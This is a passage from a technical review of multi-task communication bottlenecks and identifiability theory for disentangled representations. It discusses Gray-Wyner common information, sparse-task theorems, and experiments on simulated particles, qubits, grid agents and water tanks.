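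de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, built a trainable version for computer vision and arrived at the same range. Their loss contains βR₀ + R₁ + R₂, where β = 1 minimises the transmit rate, β = 2 minimises the receive rate and β = 1.5 weights them equally.

Minimizing the transmit rate conflicts with minimizing the receive rate when the receivers' data are related but have no cleanly separable common part. Wyner's common information is the least the shared channel must carry to keep the transmit rate at its minimum. It is also the smallest amount of information in a hidden variable that accounts for all the dependence between the two receivers' data. Péter Gács and János Körner's stricter measure is the most the shared channel can carry while the receive rate stays at its minimum. When the data must be reproduced exactly, the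 mutual information lies between these two measures. De Andrade and colleagues extended this ordering to messages that allow some error and showed that the measures are equal only if the common part can be split off.

For example, suppose one decoder needs a particle's mass and another needs its radius. Heavier particles tend to be larger, and both quantities follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.8. Their mutual information is about 0.74 bits. The Gács–Körner measure is zero, because nothing can be computed exactly both from the mass alone and from the radius alone. Wyner's measure is ½ log₂(1.8/0.2) ≈ 1.6 bits. When both decoders need fine accuracy, achieving the lowest transmit rate therefore requires a shared message of at least 1.6 bits about something like general size, which neither task is about.

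That shared message exists only because mass and radius are correlated, so it would disappear in a sample of particles where they were unrelated. Counting latent variables gives two in both cases. Measuring communication in bits therefore makes the result depend again on how the data were collected, which Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues wanted to avoid. Another limitation, which Karakasis and Saad (2026) raise in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, is that these rates measure how much two sets of data have in common and how many bits it takes to describe it, but do not identify the common factor.

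The experiments of de Andrade and colleagues support the predictions about amounts of information. They coloured images of handwritten digits and used one decoder to identify the digit and another to identify the colour. When each digit always had the same colour, most of the information went through the shared channel, and when the colours were random, very little did. When colour depended partly on the digit, the common part was harder to separate and the code was less efficient. The rates were within a factor of ten of the theoretical limits. Across their computer-vision experiments, the method transmitted 82% fewer bits on average than separate codes for each task. These results don't require the contents of a channel to be readable, because the invariance argument applies within each channel.

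### Several tasks on one budget

Engineers have recently applied multi-task bottlenecks to communication networks. In *Scalable Multi-task Edge Sensing via Task-oriented Joint Information Gathering and Broadcast* (2025), a server collects compressed data from sensors and broadcasts a message to several users, each with their own decoder. The sensors' encoder learns from a weighted sum of the information about all the tasks, using a variational bound. *Distributed Information Bottleneck Theory for Multi-Modal Task-Aware Semantic Communication* (2025) also optimises which kinds of data to use for each task, in effect including or excluding a whole kind of data at once.

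If the bit limit is too low to serve every task, the encoder has to drop some relevant information. *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint* (Stiles and Wornell, 2026) derives what the best code keeps when the inputs and tasks are normally distributed. The decoder knows which task will come up but the encoder does not, much as the question is hidden from the encoder in Poulsen Nautrup's network. Each task has a weight that reflects how often it occurs.

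In one example, one task comes up 255 times out of 256 and needs moderate precision about one variable. A second task comes up the rest of the time and rewards much finer precision about another variable. With a limit of 8 bits, the best code uses all of them for the frequent task's variable. At about 24 bits it divides them equally between the two variables, and at 32 bits it uses more for the rare task's variable.

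No single fixed prediction target of the same bell-curve type can reproduce this reversal. Stiles and Wornell proved that any such target leads to more than 5.67 times the lowest possible loss at either 8 or 32 bits. But if the signal in every task is at most twice as strong as the noise, one well-chosen target stays within 16% of the lowest possible loss at every budget. They also trained networks on a two-variable version of dSprites, and the priorities reversed near the predicted budget.

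A tightly limited code can therefore omit a variable that some decoder needs. Whether the code keeps the variable depends on which tasks can occur, how often the task that needs it comes up, how precise the answers can be, and how many bits are available.

Stiles and Wornell also proved that all the best codes leave the same uncertainty about each direction of the input. Rotating the message does not change that uncertainty. The code may therefore have to preserve the mass to a certain precision, but no latent variable has to equal the mass. In their setting, every decoder receives the whole message, and the limit on bits applies to the message as a whole. Differences between the tasks then determine what the code keeps, but they do not favor storing the mass and the charge separately. They would if the limit counted the latent variables sent to each decoder.

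## Theorems on when the receivers' tasks determine the variables, and their tests

When each decoder must use as few latent variables as possible, differences between the tasks can determine how the code divides its contents among those variables. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that, under certain conditions, this restriction determines the code up to the order and scale of its latent variables. Their theorem covers decoders that compute weighted sums and requires an unlimited supply of tasks. Other results drop one of these requirements but usually add assumptions about the data.

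### The sparse-task theorem

One encoder serves many tasks, and each task has its own linear decoder, which outputs a weighted sum of the latent variables. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the correct answers arise in the same way from n underlying variables. A task's support is the set of variables to which it gives nonzero weight, and the learner does not know the supports.

Training has two levels. For a given encoder, the inner level fits each task with the best decoder that uses no more latent variables than the true weights do. The outer level chooses an encoder that minimizes the average error of these decoders. According to the theorem, every such encoder is disentangled, meaning that its output is DPz, where z is the list of underlying variables, P is a matrix that reorders them and D is a diagonal matrix that rescales them.

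A second version of the theorem only requires that the average number of latent variables per task not exceed the true average. For a fixed list of decoders, that average is the communication loss of Poulsen Nautrup's network divided by the number of decoders. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which only one code combines perfect accuracy with the lowest communication loss. There are five:

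- If two predictions assign the same probabilities to every possible answer, they come from the same weighted sum.
- No weighted sum of the underlying variables is zero for every observation, so none of them is redundant.
- At least n of the tasks have linearly independent weights.
- Within each support, the weights vary so much from task to task that they almost never cancel out any fixed combination of the variables.
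- For every variable j, the supports that omit j together cover all the other variables.

In symbols, the last condition is

⋃ {S : j ∉ S} = {1, …, n} \ {j} for every j,

where S runs over all the supports that occur.

The underlying variables need not be statistically independent. They can be strongly correlated, and the correlations can change from task to task, as long as the same set of observations remains possible. This avoids a problem with principal components, whose directions depend on the sample. The observations can also contain details that the variables leave out.

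Linearity is more restrictive than it looks because it also determines which variables the theorem recovers. In the earlier example of a charged particle pushed in an electric field, the distance k/m + qF/(2m) is a weighted sum of 1/m and q/m, with weights k and F/2 set by the push and the field. For tasks like this one, the theorem's underlying variables are therefore 1/m and q/m, and rescaling 1/m cannot give the mass.

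### Why the count removes the mixing

The proof first assumes no limit on communication. If every decoder predicts perfectly, each learned weighted sum equals the true one for every observation. With n tasks whose weights are linearly independent, this gives n equations. Their solution is z = Lẑ, where z is the vector of true variables, ẑ is the encoder's output and L is an invertible matrix. So sufficiently varied linear tasks already determine the variables up to linear mixing.

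Counting the numbers sent then rules out the mixing. A latent variable contributes to an underlying variable if L gives it a nonzero coefficient in the formula for that variable. Any task that needs the underlying variable must receive the latent variable, because the varied weights rule out coincidental cancellations. Since L is invertible, we can pair each underlying variable j with a latent variable that contributes to it, using each latent variable only once. Every task that needs j therefore receives j's partner. Sending these partners already uses up the whole allowance, since the true code sends a task exactly one number for each variable it needs. So j's partner cannot go to any task that does not need j.

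Suppose j's partner also contributed to another variable, i. The condition on supports guarantees that some task needs i but not j. That task would have to receive j's partner as well, which would exceed the allowance. Each latent variable therefore contributes to only one underlying variable, so L just reorders and rescales the latent variables.

### Which sets of tasks are enough

This last step makes the condition on supports simpler to check. For every ordered pair of variables, some task must need the first but not the second. The table applies this check to small cases, assuming the weights vary enough within each support.

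| Supports | Does the condition hold? | What the count guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| {m}, {q} | yes | m and q each get a latent variable |
| {m}, {m, q} | no, nothing needs q without m | m gets its own, q may be mixed with m |
| {x, y}, {y, z}, {x, z} | yes | x, y and z each get a latent variable |
| {x, y}, {x, z} | no, nothing needs y or z without x | x gets its own, y and z may each be mixed with x |
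| {x, y}, {z} | no, x and y always go together | z gets its own, x and y may be mixed |

The case {m}, {m, q} is the tie described earlier between the codes (m, q) and (m, m+q). In the case {x, y}, {y, z}, {x, z}, each decoder needs two variables, but the overlaps still separate all three. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without the condition, some groups of variables would stay entangled, as x and y do in the last row.

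A few supports can separate many variables. If we list the decoders that need each variable, the condition holds exactly when no variable's list contains all of another's. Four decoders are enough for six variables, because they form six pairs and each variable can be needed by a different pair. Random supports also work. If each of T tasks needs each variable with probability p, independently of the rest, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the condition fails with probability at most n(n−1)(1 − p(1−p))ᵀ. For six variables, p = ½ and thirty tasks, this bound is about 0.5%.

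The variation within each support is harder to supply. Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate this with three fixed tasks, whose answers are x+y, x+z and y+z. These tasks meet the condition on supports, but a code can mix all three variables and still let each decoder use only two latent variables. A simpler code does even better by storing the three sums themselves, so each decoder needs one number and the total is 3, compared with 6 for (x, y, z). The encoder has then worked out the answers in advance, which is the shortcut that Poulsen Nautrup's hidden question prevents.

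A hidden question can do this with only a few cases. If one decoder must report x+y for one question and x−y for another, using the same filter for both, it must receive enough to work out both x and y, which takes two latent variables. In the theorem, each new set of weights counts as a separate task whose decoder can select its own latent variables, so the weights have to keep varying. With a fixed filter, the same proof works if each decoder must answer as many linearly independent questions as its support has variables.

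### Nonlinear decoders

Lachapelle and colleagues leave nonlinear decoders to future work, but a short argument covers smooth ones. Suppose x, y and z can each vary while the other two stay fixed, and a smooth encoder turns them into three latent variables. Two decoders each receive two of these latent variables. One has to recover x and y, and the other x and z.

The first decoder's latent variables, u and v, are two numbers that smoothly determine two freely varying quantities, x and y, so any small change in u and v changes x or y. If z changes while x and y stay the same, u and v must also stay the same, so they depend only on x and y. By the same reasoning, the other decoder's latent variables depend only on x and z. Since there are three latent variables in total, at least one goes to both decoders, and it can depend only on x.

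Adding a decoder that needs y and z isolates those variables as well. Each latent variable is then a smooth, invertible function of one underlying variable, so a latent variable for mass could be the logarithm of the mass. It could not rearrange intervals of the mass scale, because a smooth encoder has no jumps. This guarantee is weaker than determining each variable up to scale, but the latent variable still always rises or always falls as the mass increases.

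Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, take a similar approach. They first separate the block of latent variables that each task uses, then look at how the blocks of different tasks overlap. The tasks may depend on the variables through any function, but the variables must be statistically independent and a smooth function of the observations. In their informal summary, two randomly chosen tasks must have some chance of sharing exactly one variable and some chance of differing in exactly one. The formal statement requires only that each variable have some chance of being either the only one shared or the only one that differs.

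That weaker condition does not seem to be enough. For the supports {m} and {m, q}, the mass is the only shared variable and the charge is the only difference, so the condition holds. Yet the code (m, m+q) also serves both tasks with the fewest latent variables. Fumero and colleagues claim in their proof that the latent variables a task does not use depend only on variables it does not need, but m+q is a counterexample. Requiring the learned latent variables to be independent would exclude this code, because m+q is correlated with m.

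*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also drops linearity. It considers sequences of observations, actions and tasks, and assumes no particular form for the functions connecting them. It proves that a simple sparsity penalty can separate the latent variables relevant to a task from the irrelevant ones. For a self-driving car, this would separate the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from their colours. But the guarantee applies to the relevant variables as a group, so position and speed may remain mixed.

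*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) does identify single variables, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Its decoders reproduce the measurements, each of which depends on only some of the latent variables. The proof relies on anchor features, measurements that depend on just one latent variable. Anchors correspond to the easiest case in the table, {m}, {q}, where each variable has a decoder that needs only that variable.

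### Fewer tasks

*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sparse approach took more than 100,000 tasks in experiments. Its own method needed only a few hundred because it uses how the data change from one task to the next. In each task, some latent variables cause the target and others, called spurious, are effects of it. When the target is lung disease, for example, smoking is a cause and coughing is an effect, but coughing is a cause when the target is how well a person sleeps.

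Chen and colleagues first train an ordinary network with a shared encoder and one linear decoder per task. This finds the variables up to linear mixing, provided there are as many linearly independent tasks as variables. They then freeze the encoder and fit a statistical model to its output. In this model, every cause follows a standard bell curve, and every effect equals the target times a task-specific factor, plus noise. Each variable's average and spread change in their own pattern across tasks and target values, which lets the model undo the mixing. For n variables, the proof requires 2n+1 combinations of task and target value with sufficiently different patterns.

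The result requires assumptions about distributions. The model also treats the causes as independent once the target is known, although Chen and colleagues point out that they generally are not. For example, if the target is the sum of two causes, then for a given target a larger value of one implies a smaller value of the other. The separation comes from statistical differences between tasks and would work without any limit on communication.

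*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) considers only one task, a classification with many classes. The class probabilities depend on some number of independent weighted sums of the underlying variables. If the encoder has at least that many outputs, the part of the best code that the classifier uses is a linear mixture of the underlying variables. If it has fewer, the best code is generally nonlinear.

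They tested this with a task that needed eight sums, using encoders with 2 to 10 outputs. With fewer than eight outputs, nonlinear encoders had a lower loss than linear ones. With eight or more, both had a loss close to zero. A bottleneck that is too narrow can therefore lose information and also distort the variables that pass through it, which makes them harder to read.

Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which each output tracks one variable. The encoder must have exactly as many outputs as variables. The variables must be non-negative and, within each class, follow exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The outputs must also be non-negative, have a fixed variance, and be as small as possible on average.

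To see why this works, take two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, each exponentially distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. An output equal to z₁ has an average square of 2. The mixture (z₁+z₂)/√2 has the same variance but an average square of 3. The difference (z₁−z₂)/√2 has an average square of only 1, but it is often negative, so the non-negativity requirement excludes it. In the simulations, all the networks recovered the variables up to linear mixing, but only those with both exponential variables and non-negative outputs separated them, and they did so slowly. Here a cost on the size of the outputs takes the place of the communication cost used with several receivers.

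### Tests with known variables

Lachapelle and colleagues measure disentanglement by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They match each latent variable with a different underlying variable to maximize the average absolute correlation within pairs. The MCC is that average, and a perfect score is 1. Mixing the variables does not bring the score down to zero. Rotating two uncorrelated variables by 45 degrees still gives an MCC of 0.71, and a random angle gives 0.90 on average.

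The main test used 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn images. Six variables describe each image: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. Each task included each variable with probability ½ and gave the included variables random weights. The correct answer was their weighted sum plus a little noise. Each task had 50 examples, and new tasks arrived throughout training.

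Counting latent variables does not suit training by gradual adjustment, so Lachapelle and colleagues used the Lasso penalty instead, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. An encoder could lower this penalty by making its outputs larger and letting the weights shrink, much as it could avoid the noise penalty in Poulsen Nautrup's filters. The researchers therefore normalised the encoder's outputs; without this step, they grew uncontrollably.

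They compared the Lasso with the Ridge penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights and so does not change when the code rotates. After training with the Ridge penalty, they could apply independent component analysis, a method for finding linear combinations of the latent variables that are statistically independent. When the underlying variables were uncorrelated, the best Lasso network reached an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.63 for a network with no penalty.

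They then raised the correlation between the variables in steps, up to a setting of 0.99. Ridge with independent component analysis became much worse, since that analysis assumes the variables are independent, while the Lasso continued to perform well. With the correlation set at 0.9, they also added noise to the variables' regularly spaced values, which worsened the Ridge method's results but not the Lasso's. Strong correlations inflate the MCC, because a latent variable that tracks the wrong variable still correlates with the right one. This affects both methods, so the comparison between them is still informative.

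Further experiments broke the condition on supports. In one, each task needed one of three fixed pairs of variables; in another, one of two fixed triples; and in a third, all six variables. The Lasso did worse than before, and it fell behind the Ridge when every task needed all six. With pairs, Lachapelle and colleagues describe the MCC as still reasonably high. But a random rotation within each pair gives an MCC of about 0.90 when the variables are uncorrelated, so a high score does not show that the network separated the two variables in a pair.

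In another test, every task needed all six variables, but most of the weights were small and a few were large. The Lasso separated the variables almost as well as in the main test. Every task needs six latent variables under any code, but the Lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, and that sum depends on the code. For example, if a task has weights of 3 and 0 on two variables, the sum is 3. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns them into two weights of about 2.1, which raises the sum to 4.2. So this penalty, which researchers use in practice, can separate variables in cases that the theorem does not cover.

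Fumero and colleagues used yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether an image shows a big object on the left. They combined two penalties, one on the weights and one that favors reusing the same latent variables across tasks. They evaluated the result with the DCI score, which measures how closely each latent variable corresponds to a single underlying variable, here on a scale up to 100.

| Data set | DCI without penalties | DCI with penalties | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) |
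|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 16.6 | 69.9 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| 3D Shapes | 44.4 | 87.7 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| SmallNORB | 16.5 | 55.8 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Cars | 60.5 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The reuse penalty matters most when the designer does not know how many variables there are. In a test on dSprites, Fumero and colleagues gave the encoder six latent variables for three underlying ones. The DCI score was 27.8 without either penalty, 71.9 with the weight penalty alone and 98.8 with both. With the weight penalty alone, each task used the right information, but the code split or duplicated some variables. The reuse penalty removes such duplicates, as the minimality loss does in Poulsen Nautrup's network. If the reuse penalty is too strong, the latent variables collapse into a few clusters.

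The near-perfect score in this test is surprising, because the 18 tasks had only two supports, of the form {x, y} and {x, z}, and a count would allow y and z to be mixed with x in that case. The penalty on the size of the weights or the particular form of the yes-or-no tasks may explain the score.

Chen and colleagues first tested their method on data that matched its assumptions. With 200 tasks of 100 examples each, it undid linear mixing of up to 50 variables with an MCC of about 0.99 or higher. With 500 tasks of 200 examples and nonlinear mixing of 20 variables, it scored between 0.84 and 0.98, while the four methods they compared it with scored at most 0.80.

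Chen and colleagues also trained the model on 21,263 superconductors, with 80 computed properties as targets. Nobody knows the true variables here, so they trained the model five times and calculated the MCC between runs. The MCC was 0.99 with 5 latent variables, 0.97 with 10, 0.85 with 20 and 0.46 with 40. They infer that the 80 properties amount to at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. High agreement shows that the data and the method determine the code, but the latent variables could still be mixtures of the quantities a chemist would choose.

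Neuroscientists have asked whether learning many tasks can produce such representations by itself. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that it does in feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only. They call a network's activity "abstract" if its geometry lets the network learn from few examples and generalise reliably to new tasks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) studies the same question in recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next.

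The distances and angles between patterns of activity do not determine whether a latent variable can be read from a single unit, because they stay the same when the axes are rotated. Mass and charge could each have their own direction in the network's activity while every unit responded to both. This fits the first stage of Lachapelle's proof, in which varied tasks determine the variables up to linear mixing. The limit on communication then removes the mixing.

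### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal success

Accuracy on held-out data (examples not seen in training), the usual test of a network, does not show whether its code is disentangled. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if one code is an invertible linear mixture of another, the best-fitting linear decoders for the two codes give identical predictions for every input, including new ones. Fumero and colleagues found nearly the same thing in practice. On SmallNORB, the penalties more than tripled the DCI score while accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

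This makes it hard to choose the strength of the penalty. In the 3D Shapes experiments, the MCC of 0.99 came from the best of several strengths, and identifying the best one required the true variables. Lachapelle and colleagues did not try to solve this, though they mention that heuristics exist. As with Poulsen Nautrup's filters, a researcher can at least check how many latent variables each decoder uses.

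Accuracy on a new task can distinguish the true variables from a rotated version of them when the task has few examples. Lachapelle and colleagues simulated 100 correlated variables, of which only 5 affected the answer, and fitted linear decoders to either the true or the rotated variables. With 25 examples, a Lasso decoder on the true variables explained more than half of the variance in the answers, while the alternatives explained almost none. It reached its best performance with 50 examples, whereas a Lasso decoder on the rotated variables needed 150. The advantage disappeared with more data and shrank when the answer depended on 80 of the variables.

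In a related experiment, Fumero and colleagues trained two networks, one of them with penalties, on tasks that needed at most two variables, then tested both on 100 tasks that needed three, four or five. The network with penalties generalised better. Its DCI score was 59.4, compared with 29.4 for the other network, so a code can generalise better while many of its variables are still mixed.

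## Experiments on simulated physical systems

Lachapelle and colleagues could give their tasks whatever weights the theorem required. But in a physics problem, the laws of motion determine how an answer depends on the variables, and the experimenter chooses only which outcomes to ask about. Experiments on simulated physical systems therefore test whether a few such tasks are enough to separate the variables, and whether ordinary training finds an encoding that separates them.

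### A pendulum with one decoder

SciNet, the forerunner of Poulsen Nautrup's network, has a single decoder and so illustrates separation without several receivers. In one experiment, *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* tested SciNet on simulated damped pendulums, whose swings gradually die away. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds. The decoder received a time of up to ten seconds as its question and had to predict the pendulum's position at that time. The simulated pendulums differed only in the spring constant κ, which largely determines how fast a pendulum swings, and the damping factor b, which determines how quickly the swings shrink.

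SciNet had three latent variables. After training, its typical error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. One latent variable varied almost linearly with b and hardly changed with κ, another varied almost linearly with κ and hardly changed with b, and the third stayed nearly constant.

This decoder needs both κ and b, so separating them saves no communication. The separation came from a training term that favours statistically independent latent variables and a simulation that varied κ and b independently. If stiffer springs had tended to have heavier damping, the same term could have favoured a different pair of latent variables. SciNet's developers acknowledge this and say correlated parameters call for further operational criteria.

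The pendulum also shows that a plot can leave a latent variable's meaning unclear. With the mass fixed at 1 kg, the square of the swing's angular frequency is κ − b²/4. In the simulation κ ranged from 5 to 10, while b²/4 never exceeded 0.25, so a latent variable that stored the frequency would look almost the same on the plot as one that stored κ. The paper calls this latent variable the frequency in one place and the spring constant in another. The predictions would be just as good either way, but a physicist would treat the two as different quantities.

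### Two charged particles

In the main example of Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, two particles have masses m₁ and m₂ and charges q₁ and q₂ that vary between training examples. For each particle, the encoder receives a collision record of ten positions and a record of its motion near a reference charge. The second record alone determines only the ratio of charge to mass, so the encoder has to combine both records to work out a charge.

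Each of the four decoders receives a projectile's speed as its question and has to find the angle at which the projectile must strike a particle to send it into a hole. For decoders 1 and 2, the struck particle (particle 1 and particle 2, respectively) flies into the hole under gravity, and the charges have no effect. For decoder 3, particle 1 rolls across a table in the electric field of particle 2, which stays fixed. Decoder 4 has the same task as decoder 3 with the particles swapped.

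The network had three latent variables, and training gave this result:

| Latent variable | What it tracked | Decoders that received it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁, linearly | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | m₂, linearly | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | roughly the product q₁q₂ | 3 and 4 |

The force between the particles depends on the charges only through their product, so q₁q₂ counts as a single variable. The supports are {m₁}, {m₂}, {m₁, q₁q₂} and {m₂, q₁q₂}. For every ordered pair of variables, some decoder needs the first without the second, so the condition on supports holds. No decoder needs the product alone, but it is the only variable that decoders 3 and 4 both need.

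Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues identified the latent variables by plotting them against the known masses and charges. They held both charges at 0.5 while varying the masses, then held both masses at 5 while varying the charges. The plots cover only two slices of the four-variable space. If a latent variable contained a term such as (m₁ − 5)(q₁ − 0.5), the plots would not show it, because the term is zero on both slices.

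Together, the plots, filters and low prediction errors are much better evidence than the plots alone. Decoder 1 receives only the first latent variable and has a task that does not involve charge, so its errors would increase if that variable also depended on charge. Decoder 4 never receives m₁, so it could not correct for a third latent variable that depended on m₁. Similarly, decoder 3 never receives m₂ and could not correct for a dependence on it.

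It is less clear whether the communication loss had to produce this code. The earlier example with the answers x+y, x+z and y+z showed that the condition on supports is not enough if the encoder can compute part of a decoder's answer in advance. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the encoder can do this here.

A particle's path past a fixed charge depends on its mass, its starting speed v and the two charges only through the ratio q₁q₂/(m₁v²). If a projectile of fixed mass M hits the particle head-on, v is the projectile's speed times 2M/(M + m₁). Decoder 3 then needs only one number describing the particles, c₁ = q₁q₂(M + m₁)²/m₁. Decoder 4 needs only c₂, which has m₂ in place of m₁. Hiding the question does not prevent this compression, because each decoder needs the same combination at every projectile speed.

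| Code | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 | Decoder 3 | Decoder 4 | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁, m₂, q₁q₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| m₁, m₂, c₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| m₁, m₂, c₁, c₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

With three latent variables, the code that the network found ties with a less readable one. The noise penalty or the difficulty of computing c₁ may have broken the tie. With four latent variables, the last code in the table sends the least. Its total penalty is 4λ_m + 4λ_c, which is lower than the 3λ_m + 6λ_c of the code with the product unless λ_m is at least twice λ_c. The network could not learn this code because it had exactly three latent variables. Repeating the experiment with a few spare latent variables would be a harder test.

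In the version with one encoder per particle, two of the four latent variables stored the masses, and the other two each stored a monotonic (always rising or always falling) function of one charge. Only decoders 3 and 4 received the charges, and each received both. The division of the data between encoders keeps the two charges apart, but within each encoder the tasks separate mass from charge, because decoder 1's task requires m₁ without q₁ and decoder 4's requires q₁ without m₁.

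### Two qubits

The qubit experiment is a better test of minimality, because the network had far more latent variables than it needed. Three numbers, x, y and z, describe a single qubit by giving the average results of measurements along three perpendicular axes. A pair of qubits takes 15: three for each qubit and nine for the correlations between results, one for each pairing of an axis of the first qubit with an axis of the second.

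Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues chose 75 measurements at random and gave the encoder the probability of a positive result for each. Decoder 1 had to predict measurements on the first qubit, decoder 2 measurements on the second, and decoder 3 joint measurements on both. The questions described the measuring device, also as a list of probabilities.

Out of 75 latent variables, the global filter blocked 60 and let through 15, the number that theory predicts. The network in Poulsen Nautrup's 2020 preprint had no global filter. It started with 20 latent variables, and all three decoders ignored five of them. Work on SciNet had also recovered the right number of variables for a simpler class of quantum states, by training separate networks with different numbers of latent variables and looking for the point where the error dropped. The filters find the number within a single network, once someone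 has found suitable weights for the losses.

Decoder 3 used all 15 latent variables, and decoders 1 and 2 used separate sets of three. The condition on supports fails here because no decoder needs x without y and z. This failure is consistent with the mixtures already mentioned. For a physicist this mixing is fairly harmless, at least when it is a rotation, because the directions of the axes are a convention. If another decoder had to predict only measurements along one axis, that axis would get its own latent variable.

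The nine remaining latent variables raise a more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss. Only decoder 3 receives them, along with the six single-qubit variables, and the losses do not keep single-qubit information out of the nine. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the average results along one axis for the two qubits, and C is the average of the product of the two results. A latent variable could store C, or C − x₁x₂, which is zero when the results are unrelated, or C + x₁, which has no particular meaning. Decoder 3 can convert any of these into the others, and the number of variables sent is 21 in every case.

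Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues report that their network separates local parameters from those describing quantum correlations. The communication loss accounts for only half of this, because it keeps correlations out of the single-qubit variables but does not keep single-qubit information out of the correlation variables. Their plots do not settle the matter, since they show the six single-qubit latent variables and leave out the other nine. A fourth decoder that had to predict only how often the two qubits give matching results could settle it. This decoder would need the nine averages of products and none of the single-qubit variables, so the losses would then favour keeping the two kinds apart.

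The researchers do not expect the method to scale up to reconstructing quantum states in general. They see more promise in cases where someone needs to describe only part of a system and could therefore make fewer measurements.

### Three agents in a grid

In the third experiment, the receivers had different goals in a sense closer to the everyday one. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Three agents moved around a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 positions. Each agent could see its own position but not its reward, which it had 400 steps to find.

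| Agent | Coordinates that matter | Where the reward is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x and y | x = 6, y = 11 |
| 2 | y and z | y = 11, z = 6 |
| 3 | x and z | x = 6, z = 6 |

The third coordinate of each reward always matched the agent's starting position, so a well-trained agent had no reason to move in that direction.

The communication network was added only after the agents had learned to find their rewards. Its encoder received a position, and each decoder had to predict how much reward one of the trained agents would collect after a given action, with later rewards counting for less. The target was set to zero for actions that the agent took less often than chance, so it depended on which actions the agent favoured as well as how far away the reward was. Although the agents had different goals, the decoders only predicted the agents' rewards and still shared one loss.

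The encoder had eight latent variables, and the global filter blocked five. Each of the other three responded to one coordinate, and each decoder received exactly the two coordinates that its agent needed. The supports {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z} satisfy the condition and are an example of the overlapping case, in which no decoder needs only one variable. Of the three experiments by Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, this one fits the theory best, because it had spare latent variables, the tasks determined each coordinate separately, and the network recovered all three.

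The latent variables for x and z were nonlinear. The researchers link this to the position of the reward, which is near the middle of the grid along x and z but near the edge along y. Two positions at equal distances on either side of the middle are equally good for the agent, although they require opposite moves. The code may therefore contain information about the agents' goals as well as their positions. A person could still see from the plots that a latent variable tracks x, but would need the plots to convert its value to a position.

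Predicting an agent's rewards is useful only if the predictions contain enough information to act on. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues proved that choosing the action with the highest predicted reward performs at least as well as the original agent if the decoder's error is small enough. In the worst case, the permitted error shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, but they expect larger errors to be acceptable in practice.

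### An independent test with three tanks

The three-tank study by Steude and colleagues gives some evidence from outside the original group. Pumps fill tanks 1 and 3, valves connect neighbouring tanks, and sensors record only the water levels. The two inflows and the coefficients of the two connecting valves varied between simulations.

They first trained a β-VAE, the single-decoder method that favours independent latent variables, on 10,000 series of 50 time steps. It left one of its five latent variables almost unused, which is right for four varying quantities. The network modelled the water levels very well, and three of the other variables each correlated clearly with one quantity, but the variables were not cleanly separated.

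Steude and colleagues tested the communication method on the same simulation, using four decoders. Two had to predict how long tank 1 or tank 3 takes to fill with the valves closed. The other two had to predict how long the system takes to drain with all valves open, starting with either tank 1 or tank 2 full. The latent variables correlated much more strongly with the four quantities than the β-VAE's had. The researchers had expected this, because the correct answers gave the network information about those quantities that the β-VAE never received. The comparison therefore shows that the method as a whole works better, but not how much the limit on communication contributed.

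The drain questions are puzzling. Steude and colleagues do not list the variables each one depends on, but in their equations water can flow either way between neighbouring tanks. Both drain times should therefore depend on both valve coefficients, so no decoder needs one coefficient without the other. The drain questions also have no input that varies, so the encoder could compute each drain time and send it as a single number. Counted across all decoders, sending the two inflows and the two drain times would take four numbers. Sending the two inflows and the two valve coefficients would take six, because both drain decoders would need both coefficients.

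The theory thus suggests that the latent variables store drain times rather than valve coefficients, but in the plots they correlate strongly with the coefficients. Perhaps each drain time depends mainly on one valve, so a latent variable that stored the time would also correlate with that valve's coefficient. Steude and colleagues present only scatter plots and no disentanglement score, so it is hard to tell.

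They compared four methods and rated this one as one of the two most interpretable. It did worst on prior knowledge because it requires questions and answers that real plants can rarely supply.

### Knowing the variables in advance

When a system's true variables are unknown, researchers can't plot the latent variables against them, so SciNet's developers suggest other ways to interpret the latent variables. A researcher can count how many are in use, change the input and see which ones respond, or change one and see how the predictions respond. A program that searches for formulas could also look for a short equation connecting the latent variables to the measurements. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues say that their encodings were small enough to interpret by hand, but that harder problems may need other tools.

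The choice of tasks also relied on knowing the variables. In the particle experiment, decoders 1 and 2 give each mass its own task. Without them, the earlier calculation implies that the other two decoders would need only c₁ and c₂. The minimal code would then consist of these two numbers, which are not standard physical variables, and would have no latent variable for either mass. A fairer test would use experiments that scientists had run for their own reasons and check which variables emerged.

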